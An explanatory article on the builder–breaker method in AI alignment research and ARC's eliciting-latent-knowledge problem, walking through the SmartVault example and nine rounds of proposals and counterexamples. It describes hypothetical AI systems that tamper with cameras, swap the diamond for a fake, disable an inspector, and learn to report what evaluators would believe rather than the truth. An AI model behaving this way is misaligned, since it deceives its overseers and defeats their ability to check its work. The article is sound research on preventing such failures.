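# The builder–breaker method in AI alignment: answering each proposal with a constructed counterexample

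## The builder–breaker game and the problem it was written for

The builder–breaker method is a way to do theoretical research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what the people who build them intend. A builder proposes a way to train a system to behave well. A breaker then describes a situation in which a system trained that way would misbehave. If the description holds up, the builder repairs the proposal or replaces it, and the breaker tries again. The game takes place on paper, and one person can play both sides.

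*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), sets out the game's rules and applies them to a single open problem. Christiano had already described much the same routine in *My research methodology* (2021) as the way he works. He thinks of an algorithm, then of a plausible story about how it fails, then of another algorithm.

### A diamond and a camera

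The problem starts with the SmartVault, an imaginary building that guards a diamond. The vault is full of sensors and actuators, and stopping a clever robber means combining them in ways too complicated for the owner to work out, so the owner trains an AI system to run it. The system's central part is a predictor, a model that takes in the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the vault takes those actions. Humans rate samples of predicted footage, and a second model learns to predict their ratings. A search procedure then considers many sequences of actions and picks one whose predicted footage the second model scores highly.

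The search selects plans that produce good-looking footage, without checking the diamond itself. A plan can produce such footage by keeping the diamond on its pedestal, by losing the diamond and putting a fake in its place, or by tampering with the camera. A human can tell these apart by following the actions in a simple plan, but when plans are as sophisticated as the ones the owner wanted an AI for, the human can judge only by the image of a diamond on the screen.

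The owner could install more cameras and have them watch one another. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but don't want to rely on it. Extra sensors may or may not withstand a sufficiently elaborate plan to defeat them, depending on the circumstances, and an owner who has to keep adding them to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI is in an unstable position. Sending a person to look has the same problem, since in the bad case the AI incapacitates the inspector and writes the inspector's report.

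The problem looks soluble because the missing information is somewhere in the predictor. Suppose a robber is about to tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond, and the predictor correctly forecasts that image. Its computation must have taken the tampering into account, or the forecast would have been wrong. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a model to report what it knows, in roughly this sense, when humans cannot check the answer. An honest answer to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" would let the human reject the plan without understanding the trick.

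### Two reporters with the same score

The simplest attempt gives the predictor a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions in ordinary language. Humans can't supply reliable answers for the hard cases, so they train the reporter on easy ones. They let a weak AI run the vault, where its attempts at tampering are clumsy enough for anybody to spot, and label what happened. They hope the reporter will keep answering honestly when the plans get harder. ARC grants that this is plausible on its face, because the predictor already has to infer what is happening, and putting that into words may be the most natural way to answer.

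Showing how it could fail requires an assumption about how the predictor works. Christiano and colleagues assume that it uses a Bayes net, a graph of variables in which arrows show which variables depend probabilistically on which others. A variable can be as high-level as whether the diamond is in the room or as low-level as the voltage on a wire. The predictor fixes the values for the footage so far and the planned actions, computes probabilities for everything else, and uses these to predict the footage to come. The humans also reason with a Bayes net, but a different one. Christiano and colleagues use this simplified hypothetical world as their test case.

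It allows two quite different reporters. Below, *z* is the state of the predictor's net, *v* is the whole video (the recorded and predicted parts), *a* is the actions, and *h* is the variables in the human's net.

The direct translator, which is the reporter ARC wants, computes *h* = *T*(*z*), where *T* translates the predictor's variables into the human's. For example, the predictor might have a variable for each point in space that records what is there, while the human has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". *T* would then search the points until it finds the diamond and set the human's variable to match.

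The human simulator uses only *v* and *a*, a small part of *z*. It computes *P*<sub>human</sub>(*h* | *v*, *a*), which is what a human would conclude after watching that video and reading that list of actions.

| Episode | Human watching would say | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: robber stopped at the door | Diamond present | Present | Present |
| Training: robber carries the diamond off in plain view | Diamond gone | Gone | Gone |
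| Later: plan swaps in a fake that nobody could detect | Diamond present | Gone | Present |

Training adjusts a model to lower its loss, which measures how far its answers are from the labels. The human has judged every training episode correctly, so what a human would believe matches what happened. The human simulator and the direct translator therefore give the same answers and have the same loss, and nothing in the data favours one over the other. Labelling errors make the problem worse, because the human simulator reproduces them and gets a lower loss than the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues mostly set these errors aside, reasoning that a method that favoured the direct translator on perfect data would probably tolerate a few mistakes as well.

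Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) later formalized this ambiguity in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They replace the human with an evaluator, which can be any mechanism that grades answers by its own best guess, and call the unwanted outcome an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator is right throughout training but wrong in at least one kind of situation outside it, a training strategy that is indifferent between agents that perform optimally in training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training in a pattern that a model can learn, every sufficiently capable agent becomes an evaluation simulator.

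In their example, an engineer labels code snippets as correct or incorrect and gets every label right. A model trained on those labels may learn to predict either whether code is correct or how the engineer would label it. The difference will show only on snippets with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice.

The theorem for the error-free evaluator is narrower than the paper's title. It establishes only a risk, and it covers only strategies that do not favour some equally capable agents over others. It therefore does not apply to a strategy with some independent means of favouring honest agents. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI and the humans share one set of variables, whereas in ARC's test case their nets differ. ARC's vocabulary is still in use. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a proposal to train language models under varying strengths of oversight, explains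 the problem by contrasting a direct translator with a human simulator.

### How a round goes

The exchange over the easy-questions strategy makes up one round of the game. Christiano and colleagues divide a round into five steps.

1. The builder proposes a training strategy. Here it was to train the reporter on questions that humans can answer with confidence.
2. The breaker proposes a test case in which the strategy might fail: the predictor and the human use different Bayes nets.
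3. The builder says which reporter the strategy should produce in that test case, namely the direct translator.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead, namely the human simulator.
5. The builder may argue that the breaker's scenario is implausible. The builder can demand more details and look for an inconsistency among them, or can argue that the strategy would lead to the desired reporter after all.

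If the builder wins the argument, play returns to step 2 and the breaker needs a new test case. If the breaker wins, play returns to step 1 and the builder needs a new strategy. In practice, the builder often gets to revise the answer at step 3 first, perhaps by borrowing an idea from the breaker's bad reporter.

At step 4, the breaker only has to show that the two reporters have the same loss and that it isn't obvious which one training would find. ARC considers this enough to reject the strategy or ask for an argument that it won't fail, even if nobody has shown that training would probably find the human simulator.

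Step 5 gives the builder something in return, as an example from *My research methodology* shows. Christiano was attacking imitative generalization, a proposal to search for models of the world that a human can understand and use to make predictions. In his failure story, an AI predicts everything, including human behaviour, by simulating atoms. Any model that matches its predictions has to contain all the facts about atoms. Adding facts about people or diamonds makes the model more complicated without making it more accurate, so the search leaves them out. Christiano then noticed that this story was impossible, because the computer running the simulation is part of the world it simulates and can't simulate itself down to the last atom. But the problem returned when he changed the story so that the AI uses a model that is only lower-level than the human one, or alien to it.

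At step 5, a builder can't dismiss the test case by pointing out that no real neural network reasons by tidy inference in a Bayes net. Christiano and colleagues agree that none does, but reply that the test case is logically consistent and physically possible, and that it would be strange for a reporter to be honest about a messy predictor but not about a simple one.

The breaker's choice of counterexamples is also limited. A reporter that answers "banana" when the year is 2022 and answers correctly otherwise could also perform perfectly in training. ARC excludes such cases because a realistic regularizer (a training penalty that favours one of several models that fit the data equally well) would probably rule them out.

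### What the breaker has to show

A wrong answer alone is not a counterexample, because the model might have misunderstood the question or been fooled like everyone else. The breaker therefore has to argue for three claims about the case.

The model understands the question. Being able to predict what humans would say about practically any hypothetical that clarifies the terms is enough for this, though not required. A model that can do so for "diamond" and "still in the room" understands enough to answer the owner.

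The answer should be unambiguously wrong. The question should concern something concrete that a human can easily grasp, and the event should be a typical example of its kind. Swapping the diamond for a fake and running off with it is a typical robbery, while replacing its carbon atoms one by one over many years is not. The human does not need to understand how the event happened, as long as the result is clear.

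The best evidence that a model has information contradicting its answers is that it correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event while answering that the event did not happen.

ARC calls the version of ELK that meets these conditions "narrow." For example, an AI might explain influenza by viruses while the humans questioning it believe in miasma, the bad air once blamed for disease. Christiano and colleagues would not accept a counterexample built on the question of whether miasma caused the outbreak, because the human theory is too poor for any answer to be unambiguously false.

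The third condition depends on the word "know", which ARC has not formally defined. Its report instead lists signs of knowledge, such as a feature of the model's computation that reliably tracks the fact and lowers the model's loss by doing so. But a breaker's counterexample could show every sign on the list and the builder could still argue that the model didn't really know, so human judgment would have to settle it. In replies to readers of its announcement, ARC was more comfortable using its definitions to arbitrate a particular counterexample than offering them as formal ones. It argued that the cases under discussion were far from borderline, but allowed that they might be flawed in ways nobody had recognised.

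### Vague moves

Most moves in the game are imprecise. A builder usually begins with something like "only label the data we're confident about", which could be developed into many different training strategies, and the breaker tries to defeat all of them at once. If that is hard, the builder fills in details, which gives the breaker more to attack.

The game depends on each player always being able to get more precise if the other needs it. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the way mathematicians leave a proof informal when they expect that it could be formalised. If they find that they can't make a vague counterexample precise, they take that as a sign that they trusted their intuitions too far.

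Christiano fills in such details for an earlier version of the camera story, in which an AI creates a fiction for its human evaluators. Perhaps the AI fools them by setting configuration files in a way that opens a security hole too obscure for them to notice, then sending an innocuous-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. Corrupting the data might earn it a better rating if its task was to design a computing cluster, because it could then falsify the benchmarks that measure the cluster's performance. Each added detail could contradict another part of the story or something already known about the world.

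### Worst case and cascade

The method uses a worst-case standard, so a single plausible failure is enough to reject a proposal, however unlikely that failure is. If *W* is the set of test cases consistent with what is known, a strategy passes only if it works in every member of *W*, regardless of its average performance. Christiano counts a failure story as plausible if he sees no contradiction between it and anything he knows about the real world, and he admits that this stretches the word a long way.

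Buck Shlegeris distinguishes several other senses of the phrase in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021). Someone may assume the worst because an adversary is looking for gaps in their defences, or because most of the possible outcomes of a random process are bad. Both reasons are claims about what will happen. A cryptographer can assume that someone reads every message without claiming that anyone does. The assumption is convenient because a scheme that is secure under it also works when nobody is listening. ARC's usage is closest to the cryptographer's, since the breaker supposes that training produces the human simulator without claiming that it will.

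A solution must also be competitive, meaning that it costs little more than training the same system without the alignment method. Christiano rejects an algorithm if he can tell a plausible story in which it turns out to be uncompetitive or deceives its makers. Without the competitiveness condition, a builder could answer many counterexamples by spending without limit on human checking.

A cascade is a sequence in which each proposal meets a counterexample, which then prompts a new proposal. Each new proposal must also address the earlier counterexamples. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which offered $5,000 to $50,000 for new strategies, made this a contest rule. An entry had to work in a world with all the troublesome features described so far, or show that some of those features were impossible or inconsistent with one another. A strategy could qualify for a prize without solving ELK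 if it forced the breaker to come up with a new counterexample. Once ARC had posted that counterexample in the comments, later entries had to address it too.

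## The case for searching for worst-case failures on paper

Whether most alignment techniques will work depends on what neural networks learn, how they generalize, and how both change as the networks grow, and nobody knows these things yet. In *My research methodology*, Christiano looks for training methods that would work however those facts turn out. He wants to rule out egregious misalignment, by which he means an AI that strategically deceives its makers and resists their attempts to correct it. He accepts that ruling it out in every plausible case is much more demanding than making it unlikely, and perhaps impossible. But he thinks this version of the problem could be easier to work on.

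### Why the harder problem may be easier to study

Showing that a training method works in practice is slow, because a researcher has to find out how the trained models behave. Under the worst-case standard, a researcher can reject the method by describing just one way it could fail. The failure can be set in a very simple world, since the method has to work there too. Christiano and colleagues say they can test many strategies on paper in the time it would take to implement and test one.

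A commenter on *My research methodology* doubted the first of these advantages. The commenter argued that a good algorithm has to survive every plausible failure story, and that checking this seems to require the same understanding of behaviour that the method was supposed to avoid. Christiano replied that this difficulty arises late in the research. As long as failure stories are easy to find, each one quickly rules out an algorithm, and he thought the field was a long way from an algorithm that made them hard to find. He suspected that such an algorithm would have the right basic shape, but left open how close it would be to working.

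Another commenter compared the routine to counterexample-guided synthesis, a technique for generating computer programs automatically. The aim is to establish a statement of the form

∃*x* ∀*y* *P*(*x*, *y*),

where *x* is an alignment proposal, *y* is a plausible world, and *P*(*x*, *y*) means that the proposal is safe in that world. Searching for a proposal while checking it against all worlds is hard, so the technique alternates between two easier searches:

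1. Take the current proposal *x* and look for one world *y* in which it fails. If there is none, stop.
2. Add that world to a list *Y*, find a new proposal that is safe in every world on the list, and go back to step 1.

The list of counterexamples is short, so the second search never has to consider all plausible worlds. This is also why a builder must keep answering old counterexamples. However, the comparison makes the end of the game look more conclusive than it is, because a program-synthesis tool can sometimes establish that no counterexample exists, while a breaker can only report not having thought of one.

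Speed matters to ARC partly because Christiano and colleagues worry that a technique that works for human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, for instance because it relies on the AI being unable to outsmart its overseers. In 2021 they considered models too weak for experiments on many of these problems, but they could already study on paper a predictor that knows how to fool every human watching. By the time the experiments became straightforward, there might be little time left to act on the results.

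The designers of a worst-case solution also wouldn't need to forecast what advanced AI will look like or how soon it will arrive. The cryptographer in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* has the same advantage, whereas a solution built for easy situations may fail in harder ones.

Many machine learning researchers told ARC that theoretical alignment work lacks good feedback. Christiano and colleagues share much of this concern, and think robust progress is very difficult without something like experiment or proof. They believe the builder–breaker game is close enough to these, because each player must be able to make a vague move precise. The game gives weaker feedback than an experiment, since the people who invent the stories also judge them, but it can still show them that they were wrong, as it did with Christiano's story about an AI that simulates atoms.

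### A failure story that had to be rebuilt

In a December 2021 interview for the podcast AXRP, Christiano told Daniel Filan how he constructs these stories. He usually writes simple pseudocode for what a neural network might compute, often with question marks that look as if he could fill them in. He then describes a small world, sometimes with its own laws of physics, in which that program performs well. He adds an assumption about training that fits what is known, such as that it finds the simplest program with a given loss. Once the story ends in disaster, he strips it down to the simplest conditions that would still cause it and tries to design an algorithm for that case alone. He had spent the previous three months on a single case.

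The atom story is the last of three examples in *My research methodology*. The first is about an AI that creates a fiction for its human evaluators. The second concerns amplification, a family of methods in which AI assistants help humans evaluate plans by breaking the work into pieces. Christiano objected that an AI might learn its model of the world by searching through an enormous number of possible models, and that nobody could divide this search into pieces for assistants. The humans would have to use the model or fall behind competitors who used theirs, and if they used it, they couldn't tell whether events off camera were leading to a faked picture.

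Imitative generalization, which searches only among models that a human can understand, was meant to get around this. One way to write the quantity it maximizes is

log *P*(*m*) + log *P*(*D* | *m*),

where *m* is a candidate model and *D* is the video data. The first term is the model's prior plausibility, which falls as the model gets more complicated. The second measures how well it predicts the data.

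The AI in Christiano's story can easily read the video off its simulation of atoms, perhaps from the simulated bits of the computer that stores it. Any model that predicts the video equally well must contain the atoms too. Adding a statement about which arrangements of atoms count as a diamond would make the model more complicated, so the first term would fall. The second term would stay the same, because the atoms already account for every pixel. The search therefore leaves the statement out, and the humans get a model that predicts the video but doesn't show them where the diamond is.

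This is the story that failed because the computer would have had to simulate itself. The builder won at step 5 of the game by finding that inconsistency.

But the inconsistency shows only that the AI must reason about some parts of the world in a heuristic, high-level way, not that it will use human concepts to do so. Adding a statement that links a lower-level or alien model to human ideas of a diamond would again complicate the model without improving its predictions. Christiano concluded that the rebuilt story could probably happen, and went back to improving or replacing imitative generalization.

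One reader asked why the humans wouldn't notice that the model couldn't answer their questions, reject it, and tell the AI to search again. A possible answer, based on the objection to amplification, is that if the models that predict best are the opaque ones, rejecting them leaves the humans with a weaker system than their competitors have. This answer assumes that a solution must be competitive, so it would do little to persuade someone willing to accept a slower or less capable AI.

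Christiano expects stories of failure to sound stranger as they get more concrete. He doesn't mind this until a story contradicts an assumption about reality that people might want to rely on for alignment, and then he wants to state the assumption and explain why it excuses the failure. He gave Filan a practical reason for this approach, saying that if there is a simple algorithm that never produces an AI that tries to kill people, thinking about the simplest cases, even unrealistic ones, is an easy way to make progress towards it.

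### Two ways to succeed, and the odds

*My research methodology* describes two results that Christiano would count as success. The better one is a precise algorithm for which he still can't tell a failure story. Failures get easier to find as an algorithm becomes more concrete, so a fully specified algorithm with no known failure story would have passed a demanding test. The next step would be to implement it.

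Christiano doesn't expect a proof of safety even if the theory succeeds. At best there would be convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to find a plausible failure story, and experiments could still reveal something that everyone had missed. Experiments would also have to measure costs that theory can only bound. For example, it matters a great deal whether aligning a system makes training 1.01 or 101 times as expensive. He thinks applied work will probably need orders of magnitude more investment than theory even then, and wants the two to proceed in parallel.

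The other way the method can succeed is by giving Christiano a good explanation of why he keeps failing. When every algorithm looks doomed and he has no new ideas, he tries to combine the failure stories into a general account of why alignment might be impossible. For ELK, he and his colleagues describe this as a test case that defeats every algorithm they can think of and undermines their intuition that the problem ought to be solvable. Such a case could show which assumptions about real AI systems any workable approach would need, and experimenters could then check those assumptions.

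They also expect some benefit from a search that reaches neither result. If researchers know where the best strategies break down, they know what to measure and watch for in real systems. They can also draw on the rejected strategies if existing methods start to fail in experiments.

In *My research methodology*, Christiano gave a 25–50% chance of finding an alignment strategy that looks as if it works, meaning that nobody can tell a plausible story in which it leads to egregious misalignment. He told Filan that he saw a "50-50 chance or something" of an algorithm that would let people do something like deep learning without it killing everyone. On the narrower problem of ELK, Christiano and colleagues report his estimates as perhaps 50% that it can be solved in the worst case, and 25% that major progress would qualitatively change their picture within a year, and they add that their own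 views differ. Christiano also thought there was about an even chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only empirical work would matter. He expected to know by the end of 2022 whether to wind down the theoretical work.

These estimates rest largely on what Christiano calls a "soup of optimistic intuitions." One comes from his own progress, since he would have given much lower odds ten years earlier. Another comes from mathematics and theoretical computer science, where he finds that people surprisingly often either solve a problem or learn why they can't. He also takes some encouragement from modern machine learning, because it relies largely on simple algorithms that look good on paper and scale well in practice.

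Christiano also has a strong sense that people who know what they're doing should be able to avoid egregious misalignment. Some readers of *My research methodology* objected when he called it an "extreme and somewhat strange failure mode," and one pointed out that it is the default result of optimizing for almost anything. He changed the wording but kept the intuition. He compared misalignment to a malicious file that, when unzipped, makes a computer log every keystroke and send the log to a remote server. This might well happen by default if nobody took precautions, but programmers should be able to prevent it whatever the facts about compression turn out to be. He doesn't have the same intuition about a bridge that must stand up in the worst case, because he sees no reason why such a bridge should be possible. He acknowledged that a failure that can be avoided in principle may still be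 very hard to avoid, so the comparison gives some support for thinking that a solution exists, but very little for thinking that anyone will find it soon.

### Unrealistic models and an imprecise problem

ARC defends its tidy test cases as possible, if unrealistic. Christiano goes further and argues that powerful models, however messy, will probably take many steps that resemble logical deduction or probabilistic updating. He also hasn't seen an alignment scheme that works *because* a model is complicated. A larger and messier model is more likely to contain some part with a desirable property, such as a neuron that people can easily understand, but less likely to have that property in every part. If a scheme works for simple reasoning but fails for complex reasoning, he can move on to the complex cases then.

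Christiano and colleagues say they also tried several simple test cases other than the Bayes net, and that similar counterexamples applied to all of them. This makes it less likely that the difficulty is specific to Bayes nets, although every case they tried was simple.

He finds it harder to answer the complaint that the problem is imprecise. In *My research methodology* he calls this a big reason to be more sceptical about alignment than about other theoretical problems, since nobody has defined a "plausible story" or settled which assumptions an algorithm may rely on. He replies that theoretical problems don't seem to need full precision to be solvable, and that he feels there is a precise problem behind the vague one, though that feeling will persuade only people who share it.

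Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who liked the method, explained in the comments why the vagueness matters. The same story seems to apply to any proposal. The designers fail to consider some circumstance, the model learns a rule that works everywhere except there, and then the circumstance arises. If this counted as a counterexample, no algorithm could pass. Christiano replied that he starts from more or less this story, but then has to say what about the rule and the circumstance makes the AI kill people. He keeps adding detail until the story either contradicts something or seems plausible enough, and he stops after a limited number of steps because no one could specify a whole model this way. Shah accepted the answer but didn't think he could reproduce Christiano's judgments. Two careful people could therefore use the method and reject different proposals.

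The same vagueness separates the method from ordinary theoretical computer science, where the worst case might be a particular graph on which an algorithm runs slowly. Christiano calls this a real and big divergence, and expects it to make traditional theorists much harder to recruit. But he points out that they also start with rough ideas, such as a graph made of two dense clusters joined by only two edges, and seldom need to write out the whole graph to see what the algorithm will do. Some fields, including early cryptography, worked with informal stories before they had formal definitions. He concedes that theorists have better grounds for deciding what counts as a hard case, because they could list every vertex and edge if challenged, while nobody can fully describe a world. Still, Christiano can often specify exactly the part of the story that produces the failure. For an AI that reasons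 by deduction, for instance, he might be able to write down its formal language and the order in which it searches for proofs, and then show in a toy scenario how that procedure leads to misalignment.

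## Nine rounds of proposal and counterexample in the 2021 report

Christiano and colleagues test nine strategies for ELK in the game, and the breaker wins every round, though some wins are much less convincing than others. In the first, the easy-questions strategy, the human simulator makes no mistakes on the training data. The next three strategies look for data on which it would give wrong answers. The other five leave the data unchanged and add a regularizer that penalizes the human simulator for how it arrives at its answers. To defeat a new strategy, the breaker usually has to make a further assumption about the AI, the humans or the training. Anyone who doubts that a strategy fails can therefore look for the assumption they reject.

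The first counterexample requires the fewest assumptions. Training the reporter on easy questions fails if the predictor and the humans use different Bayes nets and training does not happen to favour the direct translator over the human simulator.

### Better labels

The easy questions didn't help because every label recorded what an observer would conclude from the video and the list of actions. The second strategy therefore has a trusted human operate the SmartVault, try to fool the other humans, and then label what happened.

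The operator knows more than the observer because they chose each action for its effect. Suppose a person searching for software vulnerabilities in the camera could think of a hundred. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and builds a plan around number 9. An observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone used them, and concludes that nobody has touched the camera. A reporter that copies the observer gives a wrong answer in training, while the direct translator gives the right one. Sometimes the operator's trick will fool the predictor too, and then the direct translator will also be wrong.

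But the operator's idea still came from the human Bayes net, and the observer would have understood the plan if the operator had explained it. The breaker therefore describes a reporter that does inference in the human net more thoroughly than any human does, checking for all one hundred vulnerabilities. Some inferences are intractable, though. For example, an operator could encrypt a text, and an identical observer would need exponentially long to recover it. So the breaker supposes only that the reporter makes the best inference it can from the predicted video.

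On the training data, this reporter does as well as the direct translator. If the predictor correctly forecasts that the footage will look normal, it must have identified the vulnerability the operator used. A reporter that does as much computation within the human net should find it too. If the predictor misses the vulnerability, both reporters get the answer wrong.

The two reporters give different answers later, when the vault's AI uses knowledge that the human net lacks entirely. For example, the AI might use a fact about transistors to corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless to a human. The bad reporter won't find the tampering, however carefully it reasons with human concepts, but the direct translator will report it.

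It isn't obvious that a model trained on an operator's labels would fail in this way. A human operator could have hit on such a plan only by luck, and would be as surprised by the result as the observer. Christiano and colleagues admit that luck is not the most likely explanation for so improbable a plan, but they still find the failure plausible because the reporter's training will have included nothing so improbable. They add that the best explanation might be worse, for instance that someone has assassinated the operator and a more intelligent AI has taken control.

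The third strategy is to supply the missing knowledge. People learn about the world by reading, arguing, and running experiments, which Christiano and colleagues call "doing science." AI assistants could do much more of it, and the operator could then use what the assistants learned to devise and label plans that no unaided human would understand. A reporter confined to the original human net would get these labels wrong.

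The assistants might themselves be misaligned. Two proposals for avoiding this are amplification and debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. Both rely on breaking a task into pieces small enough for a human to check. Christiano and colleagues let the builder assume that such a proposal works and that the assistants report honestly, within the limits of their abilities and resources. Christiano had already spent some time on the obstacles to debate and amplification, and he thought the most severe difficulties arise even in this optimistic case.

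The breaker objects that the proposal may require too much computation. The predictor learned its net by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its errors, while people improve their own nets only by changes they understand. There is no particular reason to expect the two processes to acquire the same knowledge with the same amount of computation. Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing a more powerful successor to AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts how proteins fold, with a model that could also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. Training the second could easily take much more computation.

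If so, humans and their assistants can learn only part of what the predictor knows before they exceed the budget for a competitive solution. The new bad reporter reasons with the best net they can reach. As far as anyone can tell, it answers every training question correctly, but it misses any tampering that depends on the rest of the predictor's knowledge.

This counterexample assumes that gradient descent can acquire at least some useful knowledge with far fewer resources than science needs, and that a solution has to be competitive. The builder could attack the first assumption by arguing that groups of humans doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can. Christiano and colleagues would accept this as a valid move, but they don't see how the builder would make the case. The builder could suggest one method after another for humans to discover the missing fact, and the breaker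 could say each time, without contradiction, that it wouldn't work.

### A model with no diamond in it

In the fourth strategy, the humans use gradient descent themselves, through imitative generalization. They search over possible changes to the human Bayes net, and a learned function predicts what a human with AI assistants would forecast after adopting each change. The operator then uses the net that predicts best to run the vault and label the videos. If this works, the net is the best that the available computation can find, which may be much better than the best that science can find with the same resources.

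The builder hopes that the search will add to the human net without changing the meaning of its existing nodes. For example, the operator might learn how transistors behave and still think about diamonds and robbers as before. But the net that predicts best may have no node for "diamond", or it may keep the node and change its meaning, which is just as bad, and worse if nobody notices. In either case, the operator can forecast the footage but has no clear way to label anything else.

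Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch, where an ontology is the set of things someone uses to describe the world. In the standard example, humans describe the world in terms of solid objects and fluids, while the AI represents it in terms of atoms. Christiano and colleagues find this example useful but unlikely. They also suspect it would be unusually easy to deal with, since scientists are good at working out how small structures make up large ones.

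The AI might also reason more abstractly than humans do, for example by making long-term predictions from principles of sociology that don't refer to any individual's beliefs or preferences. Christiano and colleagues worry most about a messy mismatch, in which humans wouldn't recognize parts of the AI's reasoning as abstractions of any kind. They point out that people can recognize some of the computations inside large language models but not many others. They think these models may use mostly human concepts, but that nobody knows enough to be confident.

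Humans might still be able to train a reporter despite a mismatch. They might need tens of thousands of years to discover on their own the code that the aliens use to simulate our universe. But if the aliens gave them the code, a computer that could run it, and the program that turns the simulation into video, humans could watch the code run one step at a time. They might then work out in a few years which parts correspond to tables and people. Once they found the right correspondence, it might be obvious that it was right, and they could use that judgment to train a reporter.

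Christiano and colleagues want the builder to describe how humans would recognize the right correspondence for any Bayes net the breaker might choose. They don't accept "maybe humans could easily recognize" it as an answer. The humans need not have time to carry out the procedure, but it should be clear that they could with enough time. Without such a procedure, the original problem remains, because the humans have a model that makes excellent predictions but no way to get information about the diamond from it.

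Matching up the two models is called ontology identification, and the rest of the rounds deal only with this part of ELK. They leave out predictors that learn or search for plans as part of making a prediction. Christiano and colleagues were very uncertain whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

### Penalizing complexity

The remaining strategies change what training minimizes. In place of the reporter's loss on the questions alone, it becomes

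loss on the questions + *λ* × *R*,

where *R* is the penalty and *λ* is a positive number that sets its weight. With error-free labels, the two reporters have the same loss on the questions, so training should settle on whichever has the smaller *R*.

The fifth strategy makes *R* a measure of complexity. The human simulator must contain the whole human model, including the relationships among its concepts, while the direct translator only has to specify where to find each concept in the predictor. The builder can increase the translator's advantage by training a separate reporter for a single question, such as where the diamonds are. The translator then needs only a few concepts, but the simulator still needs the rest of the human model to work out the answer.

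However, the human model stays the same size while the predictor can grow. Suppose the humans think about people in a room and the predictor models low-level physics. Each layer of abstraction between them, such as rigid bodies, molecules, atoms and fields, can make the translation more complicated. At some point the translator becomes more complex than the simulator.

The following numbers are invented. Let the human simulator cost a fixed 1,000,000 units of complexity and the direct translator 50,000 units for each of *n* layers:

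*R*<sub>simulator</sub> = 1,000,000

*R*<sub>translator</sub> = 50,000 × *n*

With 4 layers, the translator needs 200,000 units and has a much lower penalty than the other reporter. Their penalties are equal at 20 layers. At 21 layers the translator needs 1,050,000 units, so the wrong reporter has the lower penalty. Raising *λ* doesn't help, because it multiplies both penalties by the same factor. Asking only one kind of question might reduce the translator's requirement to 5,000 units per layer, but the penalties would still be equal at 200 layers, and the wrong reporter would have the lower one beyond that.

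Christiano and colleagues concede that the physics example isn't particularly realistic and that nobody could add layers forever, since the physical world has only finite complexity. The counterexample works only if the translation becomes very complex before the layers run out. They think that other kinds of mismatch could have the same effect and that translating the internal workings of existing deep learning models may already be quite complex.

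The report also sets the counterexample in Conway's Game of Life, a world simple enough to write down as code. Each cell of a grid is either alive or dead. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three, and every other cell is dead at the next step. The predictor knows these rules and keeps track of the cells. The imaginary humans see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block. They think in terms of objects, such as one of size 5 that moves diagonally, and have a catch-all category for things that grow and shrink unpredictably.

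The direct translator needs the exact pattern of cells that makes up an object to answer a question about it, and a pattern with twice as many cells takes twice as much space to store. The human simulator needs only the human rules for how objects behave, which Christiano and colleagues assume grow more slowly than the patterns do, so the translator is more complex when the objects are large enough. The example shows that the story is consistent when made precise, but its conclusion depends on these growth rates. For instance, a large repeating pattern would have a much shorter description than a list of its cells.

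### Penalizing computation time

The sixth strategy penalizes the time the reporter takes to answer. The human simulator has to do inference in the human net even for a simple question, while the direct translator can look up the answer.

This strategy also seems to fail when the predictor is large. If the predictor's net has 10<sup>13</sup> nodes, answering almost any question might require looking at a great many of them. Even if each node takes very little time, the total could exceed the time the simulator needs.

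But the simulator's time, unlike its complexity, isn't fixed. It makes the best inference it can, and working back from footage to causes can be very hard. The predictor has already done much of this work to make its forecast, and the translator may be able to reuse the results. The larger the predictor, the more work there may be to reuse.

To win, the breaker has to assume that the inference problems in training are easy enough for the simulator to solve in time that doesn't depend on the predictor's size. This assumption fails for some real-world problems, such as breaking encryption. But the predictor can't read an encrypted message either, so such a message might defeat both reporters and give the translator no advantage.

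The builder therefore needs a dataset of problems that the predictor has already solved but that would take the simulator a long time to solve again. There must also be no easier way to save that time. Christiano and colleagues don't have such a dataset, but they can't rule one out. They say this counterexample leaves much more hope than the earlier ones, and list the search for a suitable dataset as a direction for further research.

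Christiano and colleagues would also settle for a reporter that is not completely honest. If the fastest reporter combines a direct translator with shortcuts that sometimes give false answers, training has still found the translation, which they regard as probably the hardest part. They hope imitative generalization could then recover the translation. A human would play the same game as the reporter, using learned information that included both the translation and the shortcuts, and would then use only the translation to get honest answers. The researchers find it plausible, but less than 50% likely, that they could improve the penalties enough to force a typical bad reporter to contain a translator.

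The seventh strategy relies on the predictor producing its video last. The direct translator doesn't need the video, because it reads the facts about the diamond that the predictor worked out earlier. The human simulator needs the whole video to judge what a human would conclude from it. The builder therefore penalizes a reporter for all the computation needed to produce the values it reads. The reporter's own computation also counts, because otherwise the reporter could read only the predictor's inputs and redo the rest of the work without penalty.

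Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and the screen rips in full view long afterwards. The translator can report the theft as soon as the predictor has computed it. The simulator has to wait until the predictor has computed the rip, because the rip determines whether a human would find out. This wait counts against the simulator even if reasoning from the finished video is easy, which answers the previous counterexample.

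The breaker argues that if the predictor is so large that each further value takes a great deal of computation, a reporter can save time by searching for an argument that already settles the answer. The builder wants the reporter to stop when it finds an argument that the diamond is in the room. But it could often stop sooner by also accepting an argument that the human will *believe* the diamond is in the room. If this shortcut ever saves time in training, training could produce a reporter that uses it.

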